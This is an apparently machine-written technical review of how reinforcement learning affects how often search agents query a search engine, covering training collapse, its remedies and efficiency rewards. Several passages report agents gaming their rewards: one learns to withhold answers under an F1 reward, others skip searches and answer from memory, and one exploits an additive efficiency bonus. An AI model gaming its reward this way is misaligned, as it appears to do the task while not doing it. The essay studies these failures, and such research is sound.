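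One possible reason for GRPO's lead over Reinforce++ is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. With a reward of 1 or 0 and 16 attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.24 for a question the model gets right once and 0.5 for one it gets right eight times. GRPO therefore gives about twice as much weight to the harder question, while Reinforce++ scales every question in the batch equally. If extra searches help mostly on hard questions, this weighting will push the count higher. GRPO also gives extra weight to very easy questions, but R1-Searcher's training set left those out.

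### Telling the model its limit

Su also tested whether agents search differently when the prompt states the limit ("you have at most N searches"). The test covered only 3B instruction-tuned models trained with a format reward. The table gives the results at the best checkpoints.

| Training questions and algorithm | Searches, limit not stated | Searches, limit stated | Score, limit not stated | Score, limit stated |
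|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GRPO | 1.40 | 1.55 | 0.342 | 0.354 |
| HotpotQA, PPO | 3.98 | 1.80 | 0.403 | 0.329 |
| NQ, GRPO | 1.14 | 1.58 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| NQ, PPO | 3.67 | 2.24 | 0.356 | 0.359 |

Stating the limit moved all four averages towards two searches. Both GRPO agents searched more and both PPO agents searched less, so the range of averages narrowed from 1.14–3.98 to 1.55–2.24.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. The PPO agent trained on HotpotQA made 2.18 fewer searches and its score fell by 0.074, so at least some of its extra searches had probably been useful. The PPO agent trained on NQ made 1.43 fewer searches with no drop in its score.

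It's odd that a stated limit of three leads to an average near two. Su thinks these models have something like a single setting for how often to search, and that the message shifts it. The reward doesn't change, so the message must work through the prompt, by changing which episodes the model tries. It may lead an instruction-tuned model that rarely searches to search several times, and one that searches constantly to stop sooner. Repeating the test with a stated limit of six would show whether the average follows the number in the prompt.

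The format reward may also have raised the PPO counts. These two PPO agents, which had no stated limit, made 3.67 and 3.98 searches, while the 3B instruction-tuned PPO agents in the earlier table made 1.75 and 2.51.

### Harder and more varied questions

Song and colleagues tested the effect of question difficulty by training Qwen2.5-7B base on two versions of their question set. One included difficult questions, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed more than 20 attempts to answer correctly. These made up about 55% of the second training stage. The other version replaced them with questions that took 10 to 20 attempts.

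The agent trained with the difficult questions retrieved more and wrote longer responses. Its average test score was also higher, at 60.8% against 58.8%. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

Song and colleagues conclude that harder problems prompt the model to retrieve more. That is probably right, but the counts come from training batches, and harder batches can raise the count without any change in the model.

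Su's results avoid this problem because every agent answers the same test questions. Agents trained on HotpotQA averaged about 1.76 searches, and agents trained on NQ averaged about 1.54. So training on multi-hop questions does make an agent search more, but only by about 0.2 searches per question.

Song and colleagues also trained agents on HotpotQA alone, on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone, and on both. The agent trained on both retrieved more and wrote more than the other two. Its average test score was 60.6%, compared with 54.6% for the agent trained on HotpotQA and 43.6% for the one trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

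This is better evidence of a learned effect than the comparison of difficulty. If an agent's behaviour on each kind of question stayed the same, its average on a mixture would fall between its averages on the two kinds. An average above both means training on the mixture changed the behaviour. But Song and colleagues don't say whether the three training sets were the same size, so the agent trained on both kinds may simply have had more training.

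The search count rises much higher only if the training questions require many searches. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that sets of single-hop and two-hop questions, such as HotpotQA, do not train an agent to search over many turns. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on synthetic questions from ASearcher, it learned to make ten or more retrieval turns reliably, with no supervised stage. In DeepDive, too, reinforcement learning on HotpotQA hardly changed the number of tool calls.

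GRPO's plateau at one or two searches in Su's runs is therefore not a general property of GRPO. The questions in those runs usually need only one or two passages, so searching more may not have raised the reward. This explanation fits the PPO agents' extra searches less well, especially on NQ.

### F1, exact match and rewards for individual steps

Song and colleagues compared three answer rewards on Qwen2.5-7B base: F1, exact match, and cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. F1 led to the longest responses and exact match to the shortest. They plot retrieval counts for all three runs but do not describe them in the text. They also do not say whether response length includes retrieved passages, so a longer response does not necessarily mean more searches.

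The exact-match run may not be a fair test of that reward. Its agent scored only 29.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, below the 32.6% that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored without search or further training. On HotpotQA, it scored 62.0%, close to the F1 agent's 65.4%. Because it did reasonably well on one multi-hop dataset and so badly on the other, it probably learned something peculiar to its training, and its shorter responses may be part of that.

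Here is how R1-Searcher's four comparisons line up. The scores are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle.

| Comparison by Song and colleagues | Searches | Response length | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO against Reinforce++ | More with GRPO | Longer with GRPO | 59.0% and 58.9% |
| With difficult questions against without | More with them | Longer with them | 60.8% and 58.8% |
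| Both question sets against HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA alone | More with both | Longer with both | 60.6%, 54.6% and 43.6% |
| F1 against cover exact match or exact match | Plotted but not described | Longest with F1, shortest with exact match | 60.6%, 59.5% and 39.7% |

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result on accuracy. Their PPO agent scored 0.391 with an F1 reward and 0.422 with an exact-match reward. The F1 agent had learned to avoid answering, since no answer and a wrong answer both earned zero. When they subtracted 0.1 from the reward for an episode with no answer and 0.1 for one with no search, the F1 agent's score rose to 0.429.

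The two studies agree more than they first appear to, because R1-Searcher's F1 reward was closer to the corrected F1 reward than to the plain one. It subtracted 2 points for any malformed episode, including one without a properly marked answer. Neither study states in its text which reward leads to more searching. The penalty for not searching, like R1-Searcher's first-stage reward, encourages only a first search.

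Other researchers have added feedback on individual steps. In *EG-GRPO*, the average number of tool calls fell sharply under plain GRPO and more gradually when the algorithm also used signals about the evidence found at each step. With these signals, the agent covered steadily more of the necessary evidence even as it made fewer calls. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports a smaller effect on the count. Its agent, trained with step-level supervision, used 20.5 turns per problem, only slightly more than a GRPO agent.

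### The size and type of the starting model

In Su's runs, agents trained from the 3B base model searched least, averaging 1.0 searches per test question across both algorithms and both training sets. The average was 1.8 for the 7B base model, 1.7 for the 3B instruction-tuned model and 2.0 for the 7B instruction-tuned model. Either more parameters or instruction tuning was enough to raise the average above one search, and combining them added only a little more.

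Xu and colleagues also found that their 3B agents made a single search on every test set, whichever algorithm they used. They attribute this to the small model's limited ability to follow instructions and reason over many steps. Su's results suggest that size alone doesn't explain this, since three of the four 3B instruction-tuned agents averaged well over one search.

A model can get stuck at one search because, by the covariance rule, an outcome reward can't reinforce a second search if no attempt contains one. A larger or instruction-tuned model presumably makes a second search sometimes, which training can reinforce.

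A format reward may help small base models past this point. In their empirical study, Jin and colleagues added one when training Qwen2.5-3B base with PPO. A well-formatted episode with a wrong answer earned 0.2, and a correct answer in the wrong format earned 0.8. Exact match rose only slightly on NQ, from 0.406 to 0.428, but it rose from 0.088 to 0.323 on the multi-hop Bamboogle set and from 0.049 to 0.150 on MuSiQue.

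This pattern would be expected if the agent had gone from one search to several, because a second search helps much more on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. The format check accepts an episode with any number of searches, so it doesn't directly reward a second one. It could still encourage a second search by teaching the model to write queries that the search engine accepts. This remains a guess because Jin and colleagues don't give search counts for these runs, but curves of those counts over training could settle it.

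Search calls were plotted for two types of 7B model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The general-purpose model learned to search faster. The reasoning model rarely managed a search early on, so it had few episodes in which searching could earn a reward. With PPO it did learn to search, but slowly, and it finished with an average score of 0.344, against 0.434 for the general-purpose model.

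Jin and colleagues attribute the slow start mainly to trouble with the call format. At 14B, both types of model learned when to search, and their scores under PPO were closer, at 0.432 and 0.459. The slow start therefore looks like a weakness of that 7B model more than of reasoning models in general. Agents trained from QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that both ASearcher and DeepDive start from, learned to make dozens of calls.

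### Two kinds of plateau

A count can stop rising because the agent has reached the limit or because training no longer favours more searches. A curve of the average count often can't show which has happened, even when it flattens well below the limit.

Suppose an agent with no limit would make one, two, three and six searches on four questions, for an average of 3. Under a limit of three, it makes one, two, three and three, for an average of 2.25. The curve levels off below the limit, but the average would be higher without it. Another agent could reach the same average by making two searches on three of the questions and three on the fourth, without needing any more.

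To tell these cases apart, a plot should show the share of episodes that reach the limit and use the same units as the limit. Su's curves show queries, but the limit is set in turns. If few episodes reach the limit, it isn't cutting many short, but it may still discourage long episodes because an agent that uses up its turns without answering gets no reward.

The most reliable way to test whether a limit causes the plateau is to train again with a higher limit and see whether the plateau moves. The run also has to continue long enough after the curve flattens to show whether the plateau lasts. WebFilter's tool calls levelled off near step 20 and then started rising again.

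By these standards, Su's PPO agents that reached three or four searches were almost certainly constrained by the turn limit, but most of the GRPO agents were not. If every episode has at least one search and none has more than three, an average of 1.5 means at most a quarter of episodes can have three. Su tried no limit above four turns, so we don't know where the PPO counts would have stopped.

Even with a high turn limit, such as ASearcher's 128, an episode can run out of context or time. Outside search, *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train a 122B model to carry out tasks on a Linux command line, with a reward based on how many checks its work passed. The average number of turns doubled from 10.4 to about 20.7 and flattened after step 60. Episodes could run to more than 300 turns, so the turn limit can't have stopped the average from rising, but context and time limits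 are harder to rule out.

However, the time limit and the method of collecting episodes may have contributed to the plateau. The agent had an hour for each task, and every training step started 560 attempts but kept only the first 512 to finish, so the slowest attempts rarely counted. On a separate set of test tasks, the trained agent averaged 94.4 turns, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning, so the plateau in training was clearly not the agent's limit.

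Yang and colleagues also caution that more turns do not necessarily mean more useful work. In another of their runs, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30 because a fault in summarising earlier steps made the agents repeat finished work.

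## Why do some runs stop searching altogether?

A search count can fall to zero because the model's output breaks down until it contains no valid queries, or because the model keeps giving readable answers but no longer searches first. On a plot of searches per episode, the two look the same. Breakdowns are far more common in the published runs, especially with GRPO. The main explanations for them seem to describe parts of one process, in which the penalties for wrong attempts also damage the correct ones. It is less clear why a model whose output is still intact would give up a useful search engine. (Agents given random passages also stopped searching, but for them stopping raised the reward.)

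### How runs break down

Jin and colleagues ran into the first problem in the original Search-R1 experiments, where the reward collapsed after many steps with GRPO but stayed stable with PPO. This barely shows in their average exact-match scores.

| Starting model | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.312 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 0.336 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.350 | 0.431 |
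| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.396 | 0.385 |

GRPO scored higher in three of the four pairs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that these GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse.

Picking the best checkpoint is a sensible way to choose a model, but it hides whether training was stable. If one run peaks at 0.40 and then falls to zero, and another reaches 0.40 and stays there, a table of best checkpoints shows 0.40 for both. Su's search counts, given earlier, also come from the best checkpoints, and they often describe agents that stopped searching later in the same run.

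Runs trained with PPO can collapse too. Most of the runs in Su's sweep eventually did, including the PPO run whose search count had climbed to 4.5 on empty results. Su plots four runs that differ in model, algorithm and training questions. In all of them, the test score and the search count peaked within the first 50 to 200 steps and then crashed.

When asked for the popular nickname of a Winchester shotgun, one collapsed model produced only exclamation marks, yet the scoring program recorded its answer as "and". That word more likely came from the set-up's own error message than from the model, although Su treats it as the model's writing. The message, which appears after an invalid action, includes an instruction to put the answer between the opening and closing answer markers. It prints both markers with "and" between them, so a program that extracts the text between the markers would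 return "and". If this is what happened, a series of "and" answers is a series of invalid turns, none of which contains a search.

### Why the score drops late

Exact match depends only on the final answer, so the score can stay high after the reasoning has become incoherent. Su found 88 episodes in which the response had more than 30 non-Latin characters but still ended in the correct answer. They came from one GRPO run that trained a 3B instruction-tuned model on HotpotQA with a format reward. The matching run on NQ had several hundred more. Su doesn't give the total number of episodes checked, so we don't know how common these cases were.

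One question was whether *Jewish Currents* or *Card Player* is a progressive quarterly magazine. The model's reasoning started in English and within a few sentences turned into a jumble of Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and fragments of program code. It then correctly answered *Jewish Currents*. Su credits the search results, but the question names both options, so a guess would be right half the time. In another episode, the model correctly named Donald Trump as Jared Kushner's father-in-law, which it could easily do from memory.

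These episodes also worsen the damage. When only one of five attempts is correct, GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of +2, so if that attempt is full of nonsense, the update makes the nonsense more likely.

### Correct attempts that become less likely

Deng and colleagues found that under GRPO, the probability of correct attempts often stagnates or falls, although updates should raise it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement.

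Some runs stop searching altogether because correct and wrong attempts at the same question can be very similar. In one reported example, two attempts at the question of who won the 2015 grand final of Australia's National Rugby League send nearly the same query and get nearly the same passages. One answers "North Queensland Cowboys" and earns a reward of 1, while the other answers "North Queensland" and earns 0. The second attempt's negative advantage applies to its query as well as its answer. Because the same weights produce both queries, making the second attempt's query less likely also tends to make the first's less likely.

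GRPO's advantages add up to zero across a group, but the pushes on shared text don't cancel if those from wrong attempts are larger. For each token, the size of the push on the model's raw score for that token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.8 for one with a probability of 0.2. Deng and colleagues found that wrong attempts were consistently less probable than correct ones after about step 80. Wrong attempts can also be longer, so they contribute pushes from more tokens.

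The formal version of their argument compares the two sides. A correct attempt gains less probability, and may lose some, as this quantity grows:

p⁻ × Σ(wrong) α⟨h, h′⟩ − p⁺ × Σ(correct) α⟨h, h′⟩

Each sum pairs tokens from the correct attempt with tokens from the wrong or correct attempts in the group. The product ⟨h, h′⟩ measures how similar the model's internal states are just before the two tokens, and α measures how much its prediction errors overlap. The terms p⁻ and p⁺ weight the two sides.

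Deng and colleagues describe three phases of training. At first, the reward rises but the probability the model assigns to correct attempts hardly changes. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability slowly falls while the reward still rises. After step 120, the probability drops sharply, the updates become very large, and the reward starts to fall as well.

They also measured the effect of single updates on a 3B instruction-tuned model. They took the first 50 training questions from NQ, sampled eight attempts at each, and kept the questions with both correct and wrong attempts. For each question, they reset the model, applied one GRPO update, and checked whether the correct attempts had become more likely. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions.

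The problem gets worse as the agent learns to search, because training more often penalizes a good first query for a mistake made later. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts started with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt.

As the model becomes less confident, it samples more unlikely tokens, and these produce larger updates that reduce its confidence further. Eventually it writes nonsense. In one attempt at a question about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, it began with a long stretch of unrelated words, triggered the error message, then searched and gave a wrong answer.

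Deng and colleagues report that the number of valid searches and the response length stayed nearly constant while entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, rose sharply, so the search count gave no early warning. They recommend monitoring entropy and the probability the model assigns to its own responses, because both change before the reward falls.

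This mechanism may also explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO. In the earlier example, PPO's critic predicts a reward of 0.3 before a query and 0.8 once the useful passage has arrived. If the final answer is wrong, the query gets an advantage of −0.3 and the later text gets −0.8. PPO penalizes the good query less than the later text, while GRPO penalizes both equally. Su's collapsed PPO runs show that this protection is limited.

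### Protecting the correct attempts

To stop the decline, Deng and colleagues add a penalty to GRPO, called LLDS. For every attempt with an advantage of zero or more, it compares each turn's probability before and after an update. If the turn as a whole has become less likely, the penalty applies to the tokens whose probability fell:

penalty = λ × average of max(0, log p_old − log p_new)

When the 3B instruction-tuned model was trained without the LLDS penalty, training collapsed around step 200. With the penalty's strength, λ, set to 0.01, training lasted until about step 220, and with λ = 0.2 it was still stable at step 500, where the plot ends. In another comparison, which covered base and instruction-tuned models at 3B and 7B, all four plain GRPO runs collapsed within 300 steps, and none of the runs with LLDS did.

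Average exact match rose from 0.350 to 0.480 for the 7B base model and from 0.336 to 0.441 for the 3B instruction-tuned model. But the lower figures are the published Search-R1 scores, so differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the gain.

The LLDS penalty kept the 3B base model stable, but the model made one search per question with or without it. A variant, LLDS-MA, which protects the tokens of the final answer less than the rest, raised the average to more than two searches per question and the score from 0.360 to 0.440.

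LLDS-MA indirectly encourages the extra searching that Deng and colleagues call emergent. It multiplies the protection for answer tokens by half the average number of valid searches, capped at 1, so answers get full protection only once the agent averages two searches. The reported gain of 45.2% over GRPO is slightly too high. A score of 0.440 is 41% above GRPO's 0.312 and 45.2% above PPO's 0.303.

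### Probability ratios that shrink towards zero

In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) say runs stop searching because of changes in ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which GRPO also uses for clipping. In their GRPO run, the ratios stayed near 1 at first and later dropped sharply. They call this drop importance sampling distribution drift.

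GRPO multiplies each token's push by ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the attempt was sampled. If a token in a correct attempt falls from a probability of 0.5 to 0.05, ρ is 0.1, so the next update pushes it back up with only a tenth of the usual strength. Clipping doesn't help, because in a correct attempt it only removes the push on tokens whose probability has already risen far, and this token's probability has fallen.

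Li and colleagues define the drift by multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in an episode, which makes it look more severe than it is. A hundred tokens with a ratio of 0.95 have a product of about 0.006, but GRPO would still give each token's update 95% of its full weight.

Drift is also unlikely to start the collapse. The ratios return to 1 with every new batch, because the model that generates the batch becomes the new point of comparison. Search-R1 makes only two updates per batch, and the ratios are still essentially 1 at the first. A ratio can be near zero at the second only if the first update was extremely large. Shrinking ratios can make the damage harder to undo, but something else has to cause those large updates.

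Li and colleagues' remedy, SAPO, adds a penalty on tokens in correct attempts whose ratio falls below a threshold. They report a gain of 10.6 points over Search-R1 with the 3B instruction-tuned model, from 0.336 to 0.442, but as with LLDS, the lower score is the published one. The fairer estimate comes from training both methods themselves for 300 steps with five attempts per question, where plain GRPO scored 0.388 and SAPO 0.429, a gain of 4.1 points. Penalising every change in probability, including increases, raised the score only to about 0.40, so it helps to target the tokens whose probability fell.

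### One process or several?

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), Wu, Xie and colleagues offer a third explanation. They found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones through almost all of a GRPO run. Since the advantages sum to zero over the attempts, the imbalance probably arises because wrong attempts contain more tokens. They argue that training repeatedly makes well-formed text less likely because it happened to end in a wrong answer, and does too little to make such text more likely again.

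They estimate that 43.97% of the intermediate steps that training penalised in a 7B model were likely correct. They counted a step as likely correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in a correct attempt. The test is rough because a correct attempt can retrieve documents it doesn't need.

Wu and colleagues' method, CalibAdv, reduces the penalty on a search step in proportion to the share of its documents that also appear in correct attempts. If a step has an advantage of −0.8 and two of its three documents appear in correct attempts, the advantage becomes −0.8 × (1 − 2/3), or about −0.27. CalibAdv also scales up the positive advantages on final answers until they balance the negative ones, and it automatically inserts the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so training no longer adjusts that marker. They compared CalibAdv with plain GRPO and LLDS on the same training questions.

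| Model | Plain GRPO | LLDS | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapses at step 58 of 205 | No collapse | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Collapses at step 292 of 410 | No usable checkpoint | No collapse |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Collapses at step 40 of 205 | No collapse | No collapse |

On the 7B model, average F1 was 49.2 with plain GRPO, 54.7 with LLDS and 56.7 with CalibAdv. LLDS failed on Qwen2.5-3B, which conflicts with the stable 3B runs that Deng and colleagues report. The training questions may explain the conflict, since Wu and colleagues used only multi-hop questions and Deng and colleagues used a mix.

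Two of the other methods that Wu and colleagues tested also avoided collapse, but one agent made only one search per question and the other averaged 1.28. Longer episodes may well be harder to keep stable, since Deng and colleagues found that the model's responses became less probable with each additional round of search results. But their 3B base model collapsed under plain GRPO even though it made only one search per question.

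The three explanations are largely compatible. Wrong attempts produce gradients that are too large, correct text loses probability, and its shrinking ratios then weaken the gradients that would restore it. The exploding gradients reported by Deng and colleagues and the vanishing gradients reported by Li and colleagues can occur in the same update. The gradient on a correct token shrinks as its ratio falls. But if a token in a wrong attempt rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.02, its ratio is 20, and clipping does not limit the gradient that lowers its probability.

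The first two remedies are also nearly the same. With the threshold of 1 that Li and colleagues use, SAPO penalises −log ρ whenever ρ is below 1. Since log ρ equals log p_new − log p_old, this is the LLDS penalty applied token by token. Both methods also select the same attempts, because SAPO's code includes those with an advantage of zero, although the formula in the paper leaves them out. The main difference is that standard LLDS first checks whether the whole turn became less likely. Deng and colleagues tested both versions of LLDS on the 3B base model, where the standard version scored 0.332 and the token-by-token version scored 0.321.

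These remedies all limit the damage to correct text, so their success doesn't show which change comes first. A better test would record the probability of correct attempts, the ratios and the balance of advantages at every step of one run. The timing that Deng and colleagues report suggests that the loss of probability comes well before the very large updates.

### When the model answers without searching

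In the second kind of failure, the agent still produces final answers. The clearest example is an experiment in *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where one 4B Qwen3 model plays all three roles in a team of agents, with a different prompt for each role. A Leader splits the question into subtasks, Searchers look up information and write reports, and an Answerer gives the final answer.

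In Sun and colleagues' main method, the Searchers learn to match a teacher model that was trained to search. In one comparison run, the Searchers instead learned through GRPO from whether the team's final answer was an exact match. The researchers tested that run every 100 steps on the same 1,000 questions.

| Step | Episodes with no search | Episodes with a final answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
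| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the team went from almost always searching to never searching. In 20,000 test episodes after step 500, it made no searches, yet 99.5% of the episodes contained subtasks and reports, so the Searchers were writing reports without looking anything up. The team averaged 17.8% on the test sets, compared with 28.6% for the same team before training and 38.7% for the main method.

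Sun and colleagues conclude that the final-answer reward failed to sustain searching in this system, but they don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is the limit of 12 steps per episode. Only half of the episodes at training step 300 reached a final answer, and an episode without one gets no reward for correctness. If many episodes were running out of steps, skipping searches would have been an easy way to finish. The number of searches per episode at training step 300 would help test this.

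Finishing more often didn't improve the test score, though, and exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. The training reward may have moved differently, because during training the Answerer gave five candidate answers and the team's answer counted as correct if any of them matched. Five guesses from memory are more likely to include the right answer than one, so answering without a search may have scored better in training than on the test.

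The Leader also received a bonus of up to 0.1 for search activity, but this didn't prevent the collapse. The bonus affected only the Leader's own text, so it could train the Leader to assign more searches but didn't directly reward the Searchers for carrying them out. Once no episode contained a search, the bonus was always zero and had no effect on the Leader either.

This also explains why searching didn't come back. By step 400, none of the 1,000 test episodes contained a search, so an outcome reward had almost no searches to reinforce, even if searching would have helped.

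A single agent can also stop searching. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B base with plain GRPO, it learned to reason and answer without using the search engine, and scored 0.212. With LLDS it searched once per question and scored 0.374. A drop in the probability the model assigns to correct attempts may therefore be enough to end searching, even when the text stays readable. This result isn't inevitable for the model, though, since Li and colleagues report 0.305 for it with plain GRPO in their own set-up.

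Some shortcuts only reduce the number of search calls. In *Chaining the Evidence*, a GRPO agent's tool calls gradually fell as it began to answer from the last few links in a question without checking the other conditions.

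## When does training reduce searching without hurting accuracy?

Training can reduce searching without hurting accuracy when most of the calls it removes were not leading to correct answers. Many of these calls repeat earlier ones or belong to long episodes that reach their length limit before the agent answers. Call counts have fallen without hurting accuracy under an ordinary outcome reward as well as under rewards that favour fewer calls. The second kind of reward is riskier because it can teach the agent to search less even when that makes its answers less accurate. One run with this kind of reward ended with an agent that made almost no tool calls.

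### Fewer calls without a penalty

In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer hard medical questions in Chinese by searching the web and reading pages. They started from Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30B model already built for long searches, and gave it two stages of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. During reinforcement learning, response length fell steadily while the reward rose.

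They also compared the agent before and after reinforcement learning on BrowseComp and on its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH.

| Measure | BrowseComp-ZH, before | BrowseComp-ZH, after | BrowseComp, before | BrowseComp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per correct answer | 28.09 | 24.01 | 40.03 | 37.12 |
| Accuracy | 55.36% | 57.55% | 45.47% | 47.03% |
| Episodes finished within the limits | 67.6% | 72.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% |

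On the Chinese set, search calls fell by 15% and accuracy rose by 2.19 points. On the English set, calls fell by 7% and accuracy rose by 1.56 points.

The reward doesn't depend on length, the number of calls or a budget. A correct answer earns 1 if the format is right and 0.8 if it is not, and a wrong answer earns 0. The loss also gives every token the same weight, so it doesn't include the division by episode length that can distort GRPO.

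The limits on each episode probably discouraged long searches. In these tests, the agent could make up to 128 calls in a context of 128,000 tokens, and before reinforcement learning it failed to finish 42% of its English episodes within those limits. If long attempts at a question fail more often than short ones, the covariance between calls and reward is negative, so training reduces the number of calls.

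The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The share of finished episodes rose by about five points on each set, and accuracy rose by less than half as much. If unfinished episodes never produced a correct answer, accuracy among finished episodes fell from about 82% to 79% on the Chinese set and from 78% to 74% on the English set. So the agent seems to have gained accuracy mainly by finishing more often.

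Lin and colleagues also tried a reward that favored correct format even when the answer was wrong. The model learned to force out an answer before the context ran out. Its format score kept rising, but its correctness went up and down without a clear trend.

The supervised stages may have made short searches easier to reinforce. For each training question, Lin and colleagues kept the correct episode with the fewest actions and removed episodes with repetitive queries. But this selection happened before reinforcement learning, so it can't explain the further decline on its own.

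Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent made fewer redundant calls and searched more precisely. That is plausible, but they averaged calls over correct answers only, and training changes which questions the agent gets right. Suppose an agent answers 50 questions correctly with an average of 30 calls, then learns to answer five more with 10 calls each. The average falls to 28.2, even though none of the original 50 takes fewer calls.

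The net gain in correct answers is too small to explain the whole decline. Even if the additional correct answers on the Chinese set had taken no calls, the average would have fallen only to 27.0. But the agent may have lost some correct answers that took many calls and gained others that took few. Comparing calls on the questions that both versions answered correctly would show whether this accounts for the rest of the decline.

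### Does the starting point decide the direction?

Base models usually start with about one search per question, so the count has little room to fall. A model trained to imitate long episodes starts with many searches, some of which may be useless. Reinforcement learning would plausibly raise the count for base models and lower it for models trained by imitation.

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this idea using questions about images instead of search. Their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, could enlarge part of an image or run Python code. They fine-tuned three copies, each on its own set of 2,000 examples. A quarter of the examples in each set used no tools. The others used one call in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and four or more in the High set. They then trained all three copies for 32 GRPO updates on the same questions, rewarding only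 correct answers.

During training, the share of episodes with at least one tool call rose to about 75% for the Low model but fell to about 20% for the Medium model and below 10% for the High model. The table shows results on five test sets, with calls per question calculated as the share of episodes that used a tool multiplied by the average number of calls in those episodes.

| Fine-tuning examples | Calls per question, before | Calls per question, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
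|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.82 | 0.99 | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| Medium | 2.33 | 0.63 | 47.4% | 67.7% |
| High | 2.83 | 0.34 | 43.5% | 66.2% |

The model that made the most search calls at the start of training made the fewest by the end, and its final accuracy was only slightly lower than the others'.

The High model's calls were doing harm at the start. When Hu and colleagues took its tools away before reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 43.5% to 63.5%. The Medium model improved by 14.7 points without tools, and the Low model by only 0.3. Hu and colleagues derive an equation for an idealised version of the training:

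rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

Here, I is the share of attempts that use a tool, C is the accuracy of those attempts, and D is the accuracy of attempts without tools. This is the covariance rule for a count that can only be 0 or 1. Tool use declines when answering directly is more accurate, regardless of how many calls the fine-tuning examples contain.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of calls. The three sets had roughly the same number of tokens, so examples with more calls had less reasoning before each call, on average 161 tokens in the High set and 623 in the Low set. Hu and colleagues suspect this is why the High model used its tools badly.

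To test this, they retrained on only the 16% of High examples with the most reasoning per call, repeating them to keep the total amount of training about the same. Final accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Access to tools raised the new model's accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas it had lowered the original High model's by 2.7. Tool use didn't rise on every test set, and on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the share of episodes with a tool call fell from 2.2% to 0.6%. More reasoning before each call seems to make the calls more useful, but not necessarily more frequent.

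The near-total loss of tool use is also less likely in a long search task. D is high for questions about an image, because a model can often answer them by looking at the image. But a model can rarely answer a BrowseComp question from memory, so D is close to zero and training is unlikely to reinforce attempts with no search, though it can still make searches shorter.

Among agents with long episodes, the starting call count is a poor predictor of whether reinforcement learning will lower it. WebExplorer and DeepDive both made more calls after reinforcement learning than after their supervised stages, and WebSailor's count stayed flat. DeepDive's increase is especially hard to explain by its starting count, because both it and QuarkMedSearch started above 30 calls on BrowseComp questions, but only QuarkMedSearch's count fell.

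Context limits don't fully explain the difference either, since DeepDive's search-call count rose under a tighter limit than the one Lin and colleagues used in their tests. A higher starting count leaves more room to fall, but whether the count rises or falls depends on the covariance between search calls and reward, which none of these studies reports.

### Rewards that favour fewer searches

Ordinary outcome rewards ignore the cost of searching, so some researchers have put a cost into the reward. Song and colleagues did this in R1-Searcher++, the successor to R1-Searcher. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 805 examples to mix searching with answering from memory. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 1 and a malformed episode loses 2. Among the correct attempts at a question, those with the fewest searches also earn a group reward:

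bonus = min(2σ², 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches across attempts, and wrong answers never receive the bonus. Suppose eight attempts are all correct, four with one search and four with three. Then σ is 1 and the bonus is 2, so the reward is 3 for the one-search attempts and 1 for the others. If all eight attempts use the same number of searches, σ is zero and there is no bonus.

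Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC* (short for "optimal tool calls"), instead multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on m, the number of calls. In their PPO version, a correct answer earns

cos(π × m / (2m + c))

where c is 4, the limit on calls. That gives 1 for no search, 0.87 for one, 0.71 for two and 0.59 for three. Their GRPO version compares m with n, the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to that question so far in training. If n is zero, the same cosine formula applies. Otherwise, a correct answer earns

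sin(π × m / (m + n))

which is 1 when m equals n and lower when m is larger or smaller. In both versions a wrong answer earns zero, so saving calls can't make up for it. When Wang and colleagues added the efficiency reward instead of multiplying by it, the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

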